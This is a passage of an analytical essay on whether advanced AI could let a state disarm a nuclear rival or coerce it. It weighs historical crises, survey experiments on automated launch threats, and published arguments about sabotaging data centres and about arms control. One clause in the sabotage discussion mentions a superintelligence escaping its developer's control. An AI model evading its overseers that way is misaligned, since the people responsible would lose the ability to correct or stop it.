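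On this argument, a sudden AI breakthrough should have more coercive effect than one that rivals have seen coming for ten years. B might have started a dispute, or refused to settle one, because it thought its submarines were safe. If A then proves that it can find them, B is in a dispute that it would have avoided or settled had it known.

But if superiority worked mainly by keeping weaker states out of crises, one would also expect it to discourage challenges. *Nuclear balance and the initiation of nuclear crises* looks for such effects, and its results count against the school that expects the nuclear balance to matter.

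Downes and Glaser's other case study, the Sino-Soviet crisis of 1969, involved something close to a disarming threat. In March, Chinese troops ambushed a Soviet patrol on a disputed river island. Over the summer, Soviet officials hinted that they might attack China's nuclear installations, and in August a Soviet diplomat in Washington asked how the United States would react if they did. China had first tested a bomb five years earlier and had little ability to retaliate. Its leaders put their forces on alert, left Beijing and, in October, opened the border talks that Moscow wanted.

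The Soviet threat to destroy China's small and vulnerable nuclear arsenal was probably enough to start talks, but China gave up very little by agreeing to them. It kept its nuclear weapons and didn't accept Soviet claims along the border, and the two sides took more than two decades to settle most of the dispute.

### Cuba, 1962

Scholars on both sides cite the Cuban missile crisis as support for their view. In October 1962 American aircraft photographed Soviet missile sites in Cuba. President Kennedy announced a naval blockade and demanded that the Soviet Union remove the missiles. On 28 October Khrushchev agreed. Kennedy publicly promised not to invade Cuba and secretly promised to withdraw American missiles from Turkey.

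The Cuban missile crisis is the clearest case for those who think nuclear superiority matters. The United States had far more nuclear weapons that could reach the Soviet Union than the Soviet Union had that could reach the United States. On the first day of the crisis, Secretary of State Dean Rusk told Kennedy and his advisers that Khrushchev had to live in greater fear of American nuclear weapons than Americans did of his. Khrushchev then backed down, as Kroenig's theory predicts the side with more to lose will do.

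Several of the participants disagreed. In 1982 six of Kennedy's former officials, including Rusk and McNamara, wrote in *Time* that the crisis had shown how little nuclear superiority mattered once both sides had weapons that could survive an attack. They gave more credit to conventional forces, because the United States could stop ships and invade Cuba while the Soviet Union could do little in the Caribbean. McGeorge Bundy, Kennedy's national security adviser and another of the six, had written in 1969 that real political leaders would see it as a catastrophic blunder to bring even one hydrogen bomb on one of their own cities.

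Kennedy's behaviour fits this account fairly well. He chose a blockade over air strikes and traded away the missiles in Turkey, even though the United States was much stronger. According to his aide Theodore Sorensen, he later put the chance of war between one in three and even. American superiority hadn't stopped Khrushchev from sending missiles to Cuba, and may have encouraged him, because they were a quick way to narrow the gap.

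The Cuban missile crisis can't settle whether nuclear superiority wins concessions, because the United States had both nuclear superiority and local conventional superiority, and either might have been enough. It does show that a state can gain something by threatening war even when it isn't safe from retaliation. American forces could have destroyed much of the Soviet long-range force, but Kennedy couldn't count on destroying all of it. His staff also didn't know that Soviet troops in Cuba had roughly a hundred shorter-range nuclear warheads. Kennedy still got the missiles removed and gave up little in return.

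### The bargaining value of partial superiority

The strongest support for a gain of this kind comes from Soviet behaviour later in the Cold War. In *The MAD Who Wasn't There* (2017), Green and Long use Soviet and other Warsaw Pact sources to argue that Moscow never took mutual destruction for granted. By the 1970s the Soviet Union had thousands of warheads, and most Western scholars considered its second strike secure. But Soviet leaders worried about accurate American missiles, attacks on their command system and the tracking of their submarines, and they spent heavily on protection.

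Lieber and Press argue in *The Myth of the Nuclear Revolution* (2020) that states have good reasons to keep competing, because a secure second strike is difficult to build and an opponent can take it away. A government that isn't sure its deterrent would survive may be more careful about what it risks in a dispute. On this view, a state can benefit from its advantage without having a perfect first strike.

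Reagan's missile defence programme shows that a capability may draw offers of concessions before it works. When Reagan met the Soviet leader Mikhail Gorbachev at Reykjavik in October 1986, no American system was close to being able to stop a Soviet attack. Gorbachev nevertheless offered to halve both sides' strategic arsenals if the United States confined the programme to the laboratory for ten years. Reagan refused. Gorbachev had other reasons to want cuts, including the cost of the arms race, but he was also willing to make concessions to restrict a programme that might never have worked.

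The political scientist Robert Jervis set out the opposing view in *Why Nuclear Superiority Doesn't Matter* (1979). He argued that once each side can destroy the other, a larger or better arsenal adds almost nothing, because the weaker side can still do more damage than any dispute is worth. The outcome of a crisis then depends on which side is more willing to run risks. Evidence that governments kept competing doesn't refute this, since they may have been wasting their money. Jervis accepted that superiority could have some influence if leaders believed it mattered.

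The two sides disagree partly about how much D, the harm A would suffer from retaliation, falls as fewer weapons survive. Suppose A has a stake of 5 and its new technology would reduce retaliation from 50 warheads to five. If D falls in proportion, from 100 to 10, the highest risk A will accept rises from 5 to 50 percent. If losing five cities is nearly as bad as losing 50, and D falls only to 90, the limit rises only to 5.6 percent. Kroenig's view is closer to the first calculation, and Jervis's to the second. Kennedy's caution in 1962 suggests that he judged the harm in the second way, but another leader might judge it differently.

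Beliefs can matter even if Jervis is right about D. B's leaders don't know A's limit and may give up something minor, like the reef in the first section, to avoid testing it. If this is common, AI could give a state a usable advantage even while that state remained open to retaliation, so the fourth claim could be partly true even if the second is false.

The political value of a disarming threat is uncertain. In Green and Long's account, Soviet leaders mostly responded to their fears by improving their forces, which is not a concession. The concessions in these cases were small or came with something in return. China agreed to talk, Khrushchev withdrew weapons he had only just sent, and Gorbachev wanted limits on both sides. None of them gave up a core interest to a state that was only partly superior.

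### Threats carried out by a machine

AI could also affect coercion by making it harder for a leader to back down. In a game of chicken, two drivers speed towards each other and the one who swerves loses. A driver who visibly throws away the steering wheel should win, provided that the other driver can still swerve. A leader who hands a launch decision to a computer does something similar, because a computer won't take into account that carrying out the threat would be suicidal unless someone has programmed it to.

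Schwartz and Horowitz tested this idea in three survey experiments in Britain. In the scenario, Russia invades Estonia in 2030, and Vladimir Putin threatens to launch at least one nuclear weapon against Britain and other European members of NATO if the alliance uses missiles or strike aircraft against his troops there. In one version Russian leaders keep control of the launch, while in the other an AI system will launch automatically if Russian sensors detect a NATO missile launch or strike aircraft. In both versions, British and American intelligence agencies have confirmed the order.

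Respondents estimated the chance that Russia would use a nuclear weapon if NATO crossed this line, and said whether they would support British strikes anyway.

| Sample | Perceived chance of Russian nuclear use | Support for British strikes |
|---|---|---|
| 800 members of the public, September 2023 | 12 points higher if automated | Lower if automated |
| About 1,060 members of the public, February 2024 | Higher if automated | No significant difference |
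| 117 members of Parliament, October 2024 | About 39% in both versions | 9 points lower if automated |

In the first study, 20 percent of respondents strongly opposed the strikes when the threat was automated, compared with 11 percent when it wasn't. Respondents in the automated condition read a sentence saying outright that a computer, not Putin, would make the final decision. The researchers removed this sentence from the later studies, which may explain why the effect on support was weaker in the second study.

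The politicians were more willing to give way to the automated threat, even though they thought it no more likely than a non-automated one to lead to nuclear use. Schwartz and Horowitz suggest that they may have been less sure of their estimates when a computer was in charge, because nobody can bargain with one. The politicians may also have thought that an unprecedented threat would make backing down easier to explain to voters.

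In *Putting Armageddon on Autopilot*, an August article for War on the Rocks, Schwartz and Horowitz (2026) say that automation made the threats more credible and respondents more willing to back down. The first study supports both claims, but each of the others supports only one. An earlier version of the paper, *Out of the Loop Again* (2025), reports that explicit nuclear threats are more credible than implicit ones, whether or not a machine carries them out.

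The experiments don't test a disarming threat. Russia has no special ability to destroy British submarines in the scenario, and it asks Britain to stay out of a war, not to give up weapons or territory. Respondents also risked nothing by answering, and they knew that the system was switched on, whereas a real government would have to wonder whether Putin was bluffing or had kept a way to override it.

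If the effect is real, it may help the weaker side more. A state that fears a disarming strike could announce that its missiles will launch automatically if its sensors detect an attack. It would have more reason than its rival to accept the danger of a false alarm. The announcement would be much less useful against a rival that could disable the sensors or computers first.

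## Published arguments about AI restated claim by claim

Writers on AI often combine disarming capability, invulnerability and usable advantage in one phrase, "decisive strategic advantage", and they don't all mean the same thing by it. In Pimpale's longer essay, a state has this advantage if it can disable every other state's nuclear arsenal at once without suffering unacceptable damage. That definition covers disarming capability and invulnerability but not what the state could gain from them. *Demonstrating Restraint* (2026) considers how rivals might react if the United States got far ahead in AI. The paper uses the phrase for a very strong form of usable advantage, the ability to get one's way through every kind of power and to stay in that position indefinitely.

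In *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence* (ASI is artificial superintelligence), Oscar Delaney calls a state's advantage "decisive" if the state is almost certain to achieve its objectives against any opponent, and "overwhelming" if it could also do so while losing almost nothing. A state that was sure to win a nuclear war but would lose ten cities has a decisive advantage by Delaney's definition, but not by Pimpale's if its leaders consider that loss unacceptable. Winter-Levy complains on 80,000 Hours that the term "conflates a lot of different things in one phrase."

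### Aschenbrenner and Hendrycks

In *Situational Awareness* (2024), former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner made one of the best-known arguments that AI could overcome nuclear deterrence. He wrote that "the military advantage would be decisive even against nuclear deterrents" (quoted in *The three main doctrines on the future of AI*, 2025). According to *Nuclear Deterrence in the Age of AGI* (Goldstein and Salib, 2025), he thinks superintelligent systems would use sensors to find a rival's nuclear weapons and billions of tiny autonomous drones to disable them.

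Aschenbrenner's argument about drones is an argument for disarming capability. A strike that disabled 570 of a rival's 600 warheads would be consistent with it but would still leave 30. Delaney considers a similar scheme, in which miniature drones set off small explosions to block missile launchers temporarily, and expects it to leave perhaps dozens of warheads usable. Aschenbrenner could be right about what the drones can do even if Delaney is right that the attacker still wouldn't be safe.

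Aschenbrenner also thinks a lead of a few months could be decisive. During an intelligence explosion, when AI systems rapidly build better AI systems, a few months might separate roughly human-level AI from something far beyond it. But a state months ahead in AI still has to manufacture the weapons its AI designs. Building a billion drones in a year means making about 2.7 million a day, close to the output of the world's smartphone industry. A heavily automated economy might manage that, but probably not in secret, and the rival would have that year to respond.

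Restated claim by claim, Aschenbrenner's conclusion is that superintelligence could give a state a disarming capability once the hardware existed. He would need further arguments to show that the state's leaders would be safe, would know they were safe, and would gain something.

*Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) draws one of these distinctions itself, separating "subnuclear dominance", an edge below the level of nuclear war, from a "strategic monopoly". It says that a state that achieved such a monopoly "could reshape world affairs on its own terms." This is a conditional claim about usable advantage, with disarming capability and invulnerability taken for granted.

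They also compare a state that alone has superintelligence to the conquistadors facing the Aztecs. The Aztecs, however well they fought, had no way to harm a single town in Spain, so the comparison assumes the invulnerability that a state facing a nuclear rival would still have to achieve. (Hernán Cortés also had many thousands of local allies, so technology doesn't fully explain what happened in Mexico either.)

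The claim that A could dominate B below the nuclear level is easier to defend, because it doesn't require A to disarm anyone. A could have much better drones and cyberweapons than B while B's submarines stayed hidden. Those weapons would help A in disputes that B doesn't consider worth a nuclear war.

### Pimpale's six requirements

Pimpale gives a more detailed account, listing six requirements that an attacker must meet at the same time. Most of them concern one claim:

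| Requirement | Claim it mainly supports |
|---|---|
| Suppress launch on warning | Disarming capability |
| Locate and destroy submarines | Disarming capability |
| Locate and destroy mobile launchers | Disarming capability |
| Destroy all silos | Disarming capability |
| Defend against surviving missiles | Invulnerability |
| Overcome the nuclear taboo | Usable advantage, through willingness to strike |

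If A had an independent 90 percent chance of meeting each of the six requirements, it would have a 53 percent chance of meeting them all. This understates A's chances, because the requirements partly substitute for each other. As Pimpale points out, a state with good missile defence needs a less thorough strike.

The list omits the attacker's confidence. Pimpale's longer essay says that the attacker must be confident of intercepting whatever survives. But the attacker's leaders would need the same confidence in the submarine tracking and in the attack on B's warning system, and they couldn't test these together. The list should probably include a seventh requirement, that the attacker has good evidence of having met the other six.

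Pimpale concludes that a superpower with this ability would have enormous leverage, because it "could credibly threaten to win just about any war." The longer essay compares two ways of using the ability. The superpower can prepare in secret and strike without warning, or it can show its rival that it has nuclear primacy and hope the rival gives in without a fight. Pimpale's conclusion doesn't follow as easily as it seems to, because only an open display can give the superpower leverage, while most of what makes the strike feasible depends on surprise.

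A threat gives B time to disperse its trucks and submarines. Pimpale thinks satellites could still find most of these launchers, but B might refuse to give up anything important if it expected the rest to survive. Pimpale also imagines A hiding nuclear weapons in orbit, disguised as a data centre. A could make little use of them in a threat, because showing them to B would mean admitting it had broken the Outer Space Treaty's ban on such weapons.

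Disarming B also does not guarantee its surrender. Pimpale expects B to give in because it would be at the mercy of A's remaining nuclear weapons. Low-yield warheads would weaken the taboo on nuclear use only for the disarming strike, but B would also have to believe that A would go on to destroy its cities and kill millions of people. If B did not believe this, A would have to win with conventional forces.

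Pimpale's longer essay says the United States briefly had nuclear primacy over the Soviet Union in the 1950s, which provides a rough historical test of whether primacy gives a state a usable advantage. In November 1956 Soviet troops crushed an uprising in Hungary, and the United States did not intervene or make them leave. The Soviet army could still have overrun much of Western Europe, and American leaders may not have trusted their own advantage. These are good explanations for American inaction, but they also show how a state could have primacy and get little from it.

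A more modest version of Pimpale's conclusion seems right. If A could disarm B even after B had dispersed its forces, and B knew this, A could probably win concessions in disputes serious enough for B to believe that A would strike. Pimpale also predicts that states will expand their arsenals, shorten decision times and target each other's chip industries before anyone finishes building the satellites and interceptors. That prediction is better supported, because it depends only on what states fear.

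### A strike that is possible but too risky

A reader can also accept most of Pimpale's engineering claims and still expect no strike. Suppose a large lead in AI lets A find nearly all of B's weapons, delay B's launch orders for some hours, and shoot down most of what remains. A's leaders might still consider the risk of striking unacceptable. A would then have a disarming capability, and might even be safe from retaliation, but its leaders wouldn't be confident enough to act.

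That view fits the calculations in the earlier sections fairly well, at least for a government at peace that values its cities. It would fail for an attacker that could bear much more damage, or for one that thought B was about to attack anyway.

A might also get much of what it wanted without striking. It could make a series of small demands, none worth a nuclear war to B, while using deniable cyberattacks to slow B's economy and weapons research. Nobody can be sure where B would stop tolerating this. B's leaders might put up with years of economic damage and then overreact to a minor insult.

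Nuclear weapons may therefore only give B time. If B uses that time to develop comparable AI and protect its forces, its deterrent could last. If it can't, A's lead may keep growing until A thinks a strike is safe enough. Deterrence could therefore hold in the year that A takes the lead but no longer hold ten years later.

### Winter-Levy and Lalwani

The best-known sceptics are Winter-Levy and Lalwani, who wrote *The End of Mutual Assured Destruction?* for *Foreign Affairs* in 2025 and discussed it at length on 80,000 Hours. They think AI will probably not remove major nuclear powers' ability to retaliate. Winter-Levy argues that if even one submarine escapes, "that's probably enough to deprive you of any meaningful notion ..."

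This claim about submarines depends on a damage threshold, meaning how much damage the attacking leader would accept. If a surviving submarine fires 200 warheads at an undefended country, almost any leader would call the result a disaster. If missile defences stop 99 percent of them, two get through on average. A leader who won't lose one city for any prize would still be deterred, but one already at war and expecting to lose 50 cities might accept the damage from two warheads.

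Winter-Levy describes the dispute over damage limitation and adds that technology can't settle how much damage a state would accept. But elsewhere in the interview he says that the attacker must get close to 100 percent certainty, which is true only of attackers with a low tolerance for damage. Stated more exactly, his conclusion is that AI probably won't make a disarming strike acceptable to a leader whose country is at peace and who is unwilling to risk a few cities.

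The same qualification limits what the argument shows about coercion. Even if AI can't give A a perfect strike, B might still fear an imperfect one enough to make a minor concession. Winter-Levy and Lalwani allow for this, since they think nuclear weapons limit coercion mainly on matters like territory and a government's survival.

They also argue that technological superiority often fails to produce political control, citing the American defeats in Vietnam and Afghanistan. These defeats are good evidence against the idea that superintelligence would let a state run the world as it liked, but weaker evidence about whether it could win a single demand. The United States was trying to decide who governed those countries, with its troops fighting there for years, whereas A might only want B to abandon one island. North Vietnam and the Taliban also had no nuclear weapons, so neither war shows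 how much A could gain from being able to destroy B's nuclear weapons.

Another argument is that AI could let a state bypass nuclear weapons and coerce its rivals by economic or digital means. Winter-Levy thinks new forms of pressure are possible but doubts they would be enough. Like Fearon, he points to North Korea, whose economy is about a thousandth the size of the American and South Korean economies combined. He calls the record of sanctions, information campaigns and cyberattacks against nuclear-armed states "extremely mixed", and thinks even that is generous. To bring full dominance, these methods would have to work much better with AI than they have so far, including on issues the target considers vital.

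### What very fast progress would change

Lalwani says that the answer could change if AI goes from below human ability to far above it within weeks or months. Winter-Levy thinks the danger depends on how quickly AI progress becomes a military advantage and how quickly the threatened state adapts. If the advantage comes first, there is a window of vulnerability.

The attacker has delays too. Suppose A's AI system discovers in January how to find B's submarines from data that A already collects. A needs 18 months to check the method, revise its war plans and train its crews. B learns of the discovery after nine months and needs another 15 to counter it. A's leaders then have a six-month window to decide on a strike that nobody has rehearsed. Skipping tests would lengthen the window but give them less reason to trust the plan.

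B might not notice better analysis of existing data, but it would see thousands of drones and interceptors and might become frightened years before the system worked.

Winter-Levy expects political and institutional delays to outlast the technical ones, but he says nobody can know for how long. This is one of the weaker points in the case that deterrence will hold, because governments' usual delays may be a poor guide to how A would act if its leaders believed they had six months to use an advantage or lose it.

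### Fearon

In the collection by Kreps and colleagues, Fearon writes that it's "not likely that AGI could produce high confidence" in a disarming strike against a state with well-postured forces. His claim is about the attacker's confidence, and he limits it to states that have arranged their forces well.

Fearon thinks a threatened state has many options. He reports a suggestion by his colleague Andrew Lim that countries worried about submarines becoming easy to find at sea could put missile submarines in large lakes, such as Lake Superior, Lake Baikal or Qinghai Lake. This is good evidence that a state can protect its deterrent even if AI makes the oceans unsafe, but it doesn't show that every state will. Britain normally has one missile submarine on patrol, so an attacker would have to find only one boat at sea.

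Fearon says that to undo the nuclear revolution, AGI would have to make possible either a successful disarming strike or a nearly perfect defence. But an imperfect strike and an imperfect defence can work together. In the 300-weapon example, combining a strike with missile defence gave A a 74 percent chance that no weapon would land, although neither would have protected A well alone. The remaining 26 percent is still a terrible risk for most governments, but someone who judged each measure separately would conclude that A was nowhere near safe.

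Fearon accepts that AGI could reduce the damage an attacker expects from retaliation, and predicts that the target would respond. He guesses that a deliberate strike would remain unlikely, and that the greater danger would come from two states fearing each other's first strike in an intense crisis. He also thinks that the first states to use AGI well on the battlefield might seize marginal territory, even from a nuclear-armed opponent. So he expects AGI to bring some usable advantage, though much less than dominance.

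Fearon concludes that getting AGI first wouldn't produce a military leap that would justify panic or very costly measures now. This is a reasonable conclusion about what A would gain, but it doesn't show that B will stay calm. In the same collection, Mueller and the AI policy researcher Miles Brundage both warn that a state could attack because it feared losing its deterrent. If B's leaders don't know Fearon's argument or don't believe it, A could face this danger even if it never has a disarming capability.

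### Goldstein and Salib's two possibilities

Goldstein and Salib try to avoid predicting whether AGI will break nuclear deterrence. They argue that if AGI leaves deterrence intact, the winner of the AGI race "will not, in fact, 'rule the world.'" If AGI breaks deterrence, they argue, it endangers everyone, because threatened states will take desperate measures to keep their ability to retaliate. They think nuclear deterrence matters more than who gets AGI first in either case.

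Goldstein and Salib expect the winner of a race to AGI to gain a great deal even if deterrence holds. Nuclear weapons didn't let the United States stop Russia from invading Ukraine, because the invasion didn't threaten American survival. A country with AGI could similarly win proxy wars while its rivals kept their deterrents, so it would have a usable advantage without being able to disarm anyone. Goldstein and Salib think that if the United States lost the race, it might be unable to stop Chinese expansion in the South China Sea, though it could still protect its own territory.

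One published prediction is that, if AGI breaks deterrence, the first country to have it will become the only nuclear-armed one and will demand tribute or annex large areas. This skips several steps, because the country would also have to be safe, know that it was safe, and be willing to carry out its threats. Goldstein and Salib suggest one reason it might not be safe, which is that a weaker state could threaten to cause a nuclear winter by detonating a hidden stockpile of nuclear weapons on its own territory. Missile defence couldn't stop this, since nothing would be launched. The threat would depend on disputed climate effects, but a cautious attacker couldn't ignore it.

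The two possibilities also leave out what B believes. The desperate measures they describe, such as giving more people authority to launch or installing dead-hand systems, are responses to fear, so they could happen even if B's deterrent was sound:

| | B thinks its deterrent works | B thinks its deterrent is failing |
|---|---|---|
| **B's deterrent works** | A gains mainly in proxy wars and minor disputes | B takes dangerous measures it doesn't need |
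| **A could disarm B** | A can strike by surprise but can hardly coerce B | A can threaten B, and B may take dangerous measures |

Goldstein and Salib mostly discuss the cases in which B is right. Including the other two would strengthen their argument, because AGI could then threaten international security without breaking deterrence.

### Sabotage and crises

Hendrycks and colleagues expect great powers to hack, or even bomb, a rival's data centres to stop it from building superintelligence alone. They call this mutual assured AI malfunction (MAIM), and their prediction depends heavily on what the powers believe.

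Delaney breaks their argument into three steps for a scenario in which the United States is ahead in AI. First, China expects to lose nearly all its power if the United States alone develops superintelligence. Second, China delays American AI by at least six months, through anything from cyberattacks to missile strikes. Third, the United States backs down rather than risk a world war. Delaney gives these steps probabilities of 70, 60 and 60 percent, each assuming that the earlier ones have happened, so the probability of the whole sequence is about 25 percent.

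The 70 percent is a judgment about what China will expect. If Chinese leaders became convinced that their nuclear weapons would still protect them, and the figure fell to 35 percent, the total would fall to about 13 percent, even if they were wrong. Delaney notes that China could also fear a superintelligence that escaped American control, so the 70 percent doesn't require a fear of being disarmed.

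B's leaders would also have to believe that A might use its advantage against them. *Demonstrating Restraint* uses the word "trampling" for the fear that the United States would use its advantage to threaten another country's survival. Suppose B's leaders see a 40 percent chance that AGI will let A disarm them, and a 30 percent chance that A would then take everything they value, a loss of 100. Their expected loss is 12. If sabotaging A's data centres would halve the danger, it reduces their expected loss by 6. If it also carries a 4 percent chance of a war in which they would lose 100, it adds 4, so on average they gain by sabotage, whether or not A could actually find B's weapons.

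If A could convince B that the chance of being trampled was only 15 percent, sabotage would prevent an expected loss of 3 but still cause a loss of 4. A might therefore prevent an attack by being more reassuring, even if B's fear of A's technology didn't change. But Delaney points out that it's hard for A to make a promise now that would still bind it after it gained a decisive advantage.

The MAIM argument also assumes that B's nuclear deterrent still works when the sabotage happens. If A could already disarm B, A would have little reason to back down. B therefore has to believe that its weapons will protect it now but not in a few years. This is plausible, but it gives B limited time to act.

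Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, give several reasons to doubt that fear of a rival's AI would lead to preventive war. Policymakers may dismiss superintelligence as science fiction, and they would hesitate to attack a nuclear-armed country for doing something that looks harmless. Cyberattacks might also fail to stop the programme. But Rendall et al. think a state might risk nuclear war rather than accept a rival's decisive advantage, especially if the rival's AI was clearly undergoing an intelligence explosion.

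Winter-Levy adds that leaders know what a nuclear war would look like, while life under a rival's AGI is much harder to picture and might not be so bad. That should make them more reluctant to bomb a data centre than to hack one.

Rendall and colleagues write that even unjustified worries about a first strike "might make states quick on the trigger in a crisis." This could happen even if nobody had planned an attack and B was not vulnerable, as long as B thought that it might be vulnerable and that it could lose the chance to fire by waiting. They also point out that AI is harder to count than planes or missiles, so two governments could easily disagree about which of them is ahead.

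### What each policy depends on

Writers recommend quite different policies based on these arguments. Leaders can choose most of these policies because of a belief alone, but whether a policy is wise usually depends on more than that belief. In this table, A is the state ahead in AI and B is its nuclear-armed rival.

| Policy | What is enough for leaders to choose it | What would make it a good choice |
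|---|---|---|
| A races for AGI to dominate B | A's leaders expect a usable advantage | The advantage is real. If A has to strike, it also needs disarming capability, enough safety from retaliation, and justified confidence |
| B races so that A doesn't get AGI first | B believes that A could disarm or dominate it | The danger is real, and B couldn't protect its deterrent more cheaply |
| B sabotages A's AI | B believes that A could disarm or dominate it | The danger is real, and sabotage reduces it by more than it raises the risk of war |
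| A and B negotiate limits | B is afraid, and A fears how B will react | B's fear alone can be enough, if both can check compliance |
| B relies on its existing deterrent | B believes that enough of its weapons would survive | A isn't confident of escaping unacceptable damage, and B isn't frightened into dangerous measures |

The argument for racing for dominance assumes the most. Tan's model of the AGI race assumes that the country that comes second has no credible second strike and ends up with almost nothing. If that country kept its nuclear deterrent, and therefore its territory and government, coming second would be much less frightening and both sides would have less reason to hurry. Fearon separately objects that if AGI could do anything physics allows, nobody should trust even their own government with it, so racing to get it first would make little sense.

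A state could still want to be strong in AI for defensive reasons. Generous and colleagues think constant innovation might let a country keep its ability to retaliate, though they warn that this could start an arms race. But B would only need to be close enough behind A to notice new threats and fix its weaknesses in time.

Pimpale doubts that the leading state, A, would accept limits that benefit only the lagging state, B. That doubt is justified if A cares only about winning. But if B's fear could lead it to sabotage A's data centres or put its missiles on a more dangerous alert, A also gains from reassuring B. The two states could then have reason to negotiate even if they disagree about whether AI could really disarm anyone.

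Checking compliance is harder. In the collection by Kreps and colleagues, the political scientists Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe argue that AI is a poor subject for traditional arms control because its civilian and military uses are so alike. A treaty could limit hardware instead. Pimpale suggests caps on satellite constellations and missile interceptors, which the other side could count much more easily than inspect software. Such caps wouldn't stop A from getting better at analysing its existing data, and that progress would be the hardest for B to see.

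Relying on existing deterrents can work even if A is able to destroy B's whole force, as long as A's leaders aren't sure they can. The policy could fail if A's leaders became overconfident, or if B lost faith in its own weapons and put them on hair-trigger alert. Lalwani recommends that governments check their nuclear systems for weaknesses that advanced AI could exploit, and be careful with public claims about racing to build an AI wonder weapon. The checks would make B's deterrent more reliable, and more careful claims would give B less reason to doubt it.
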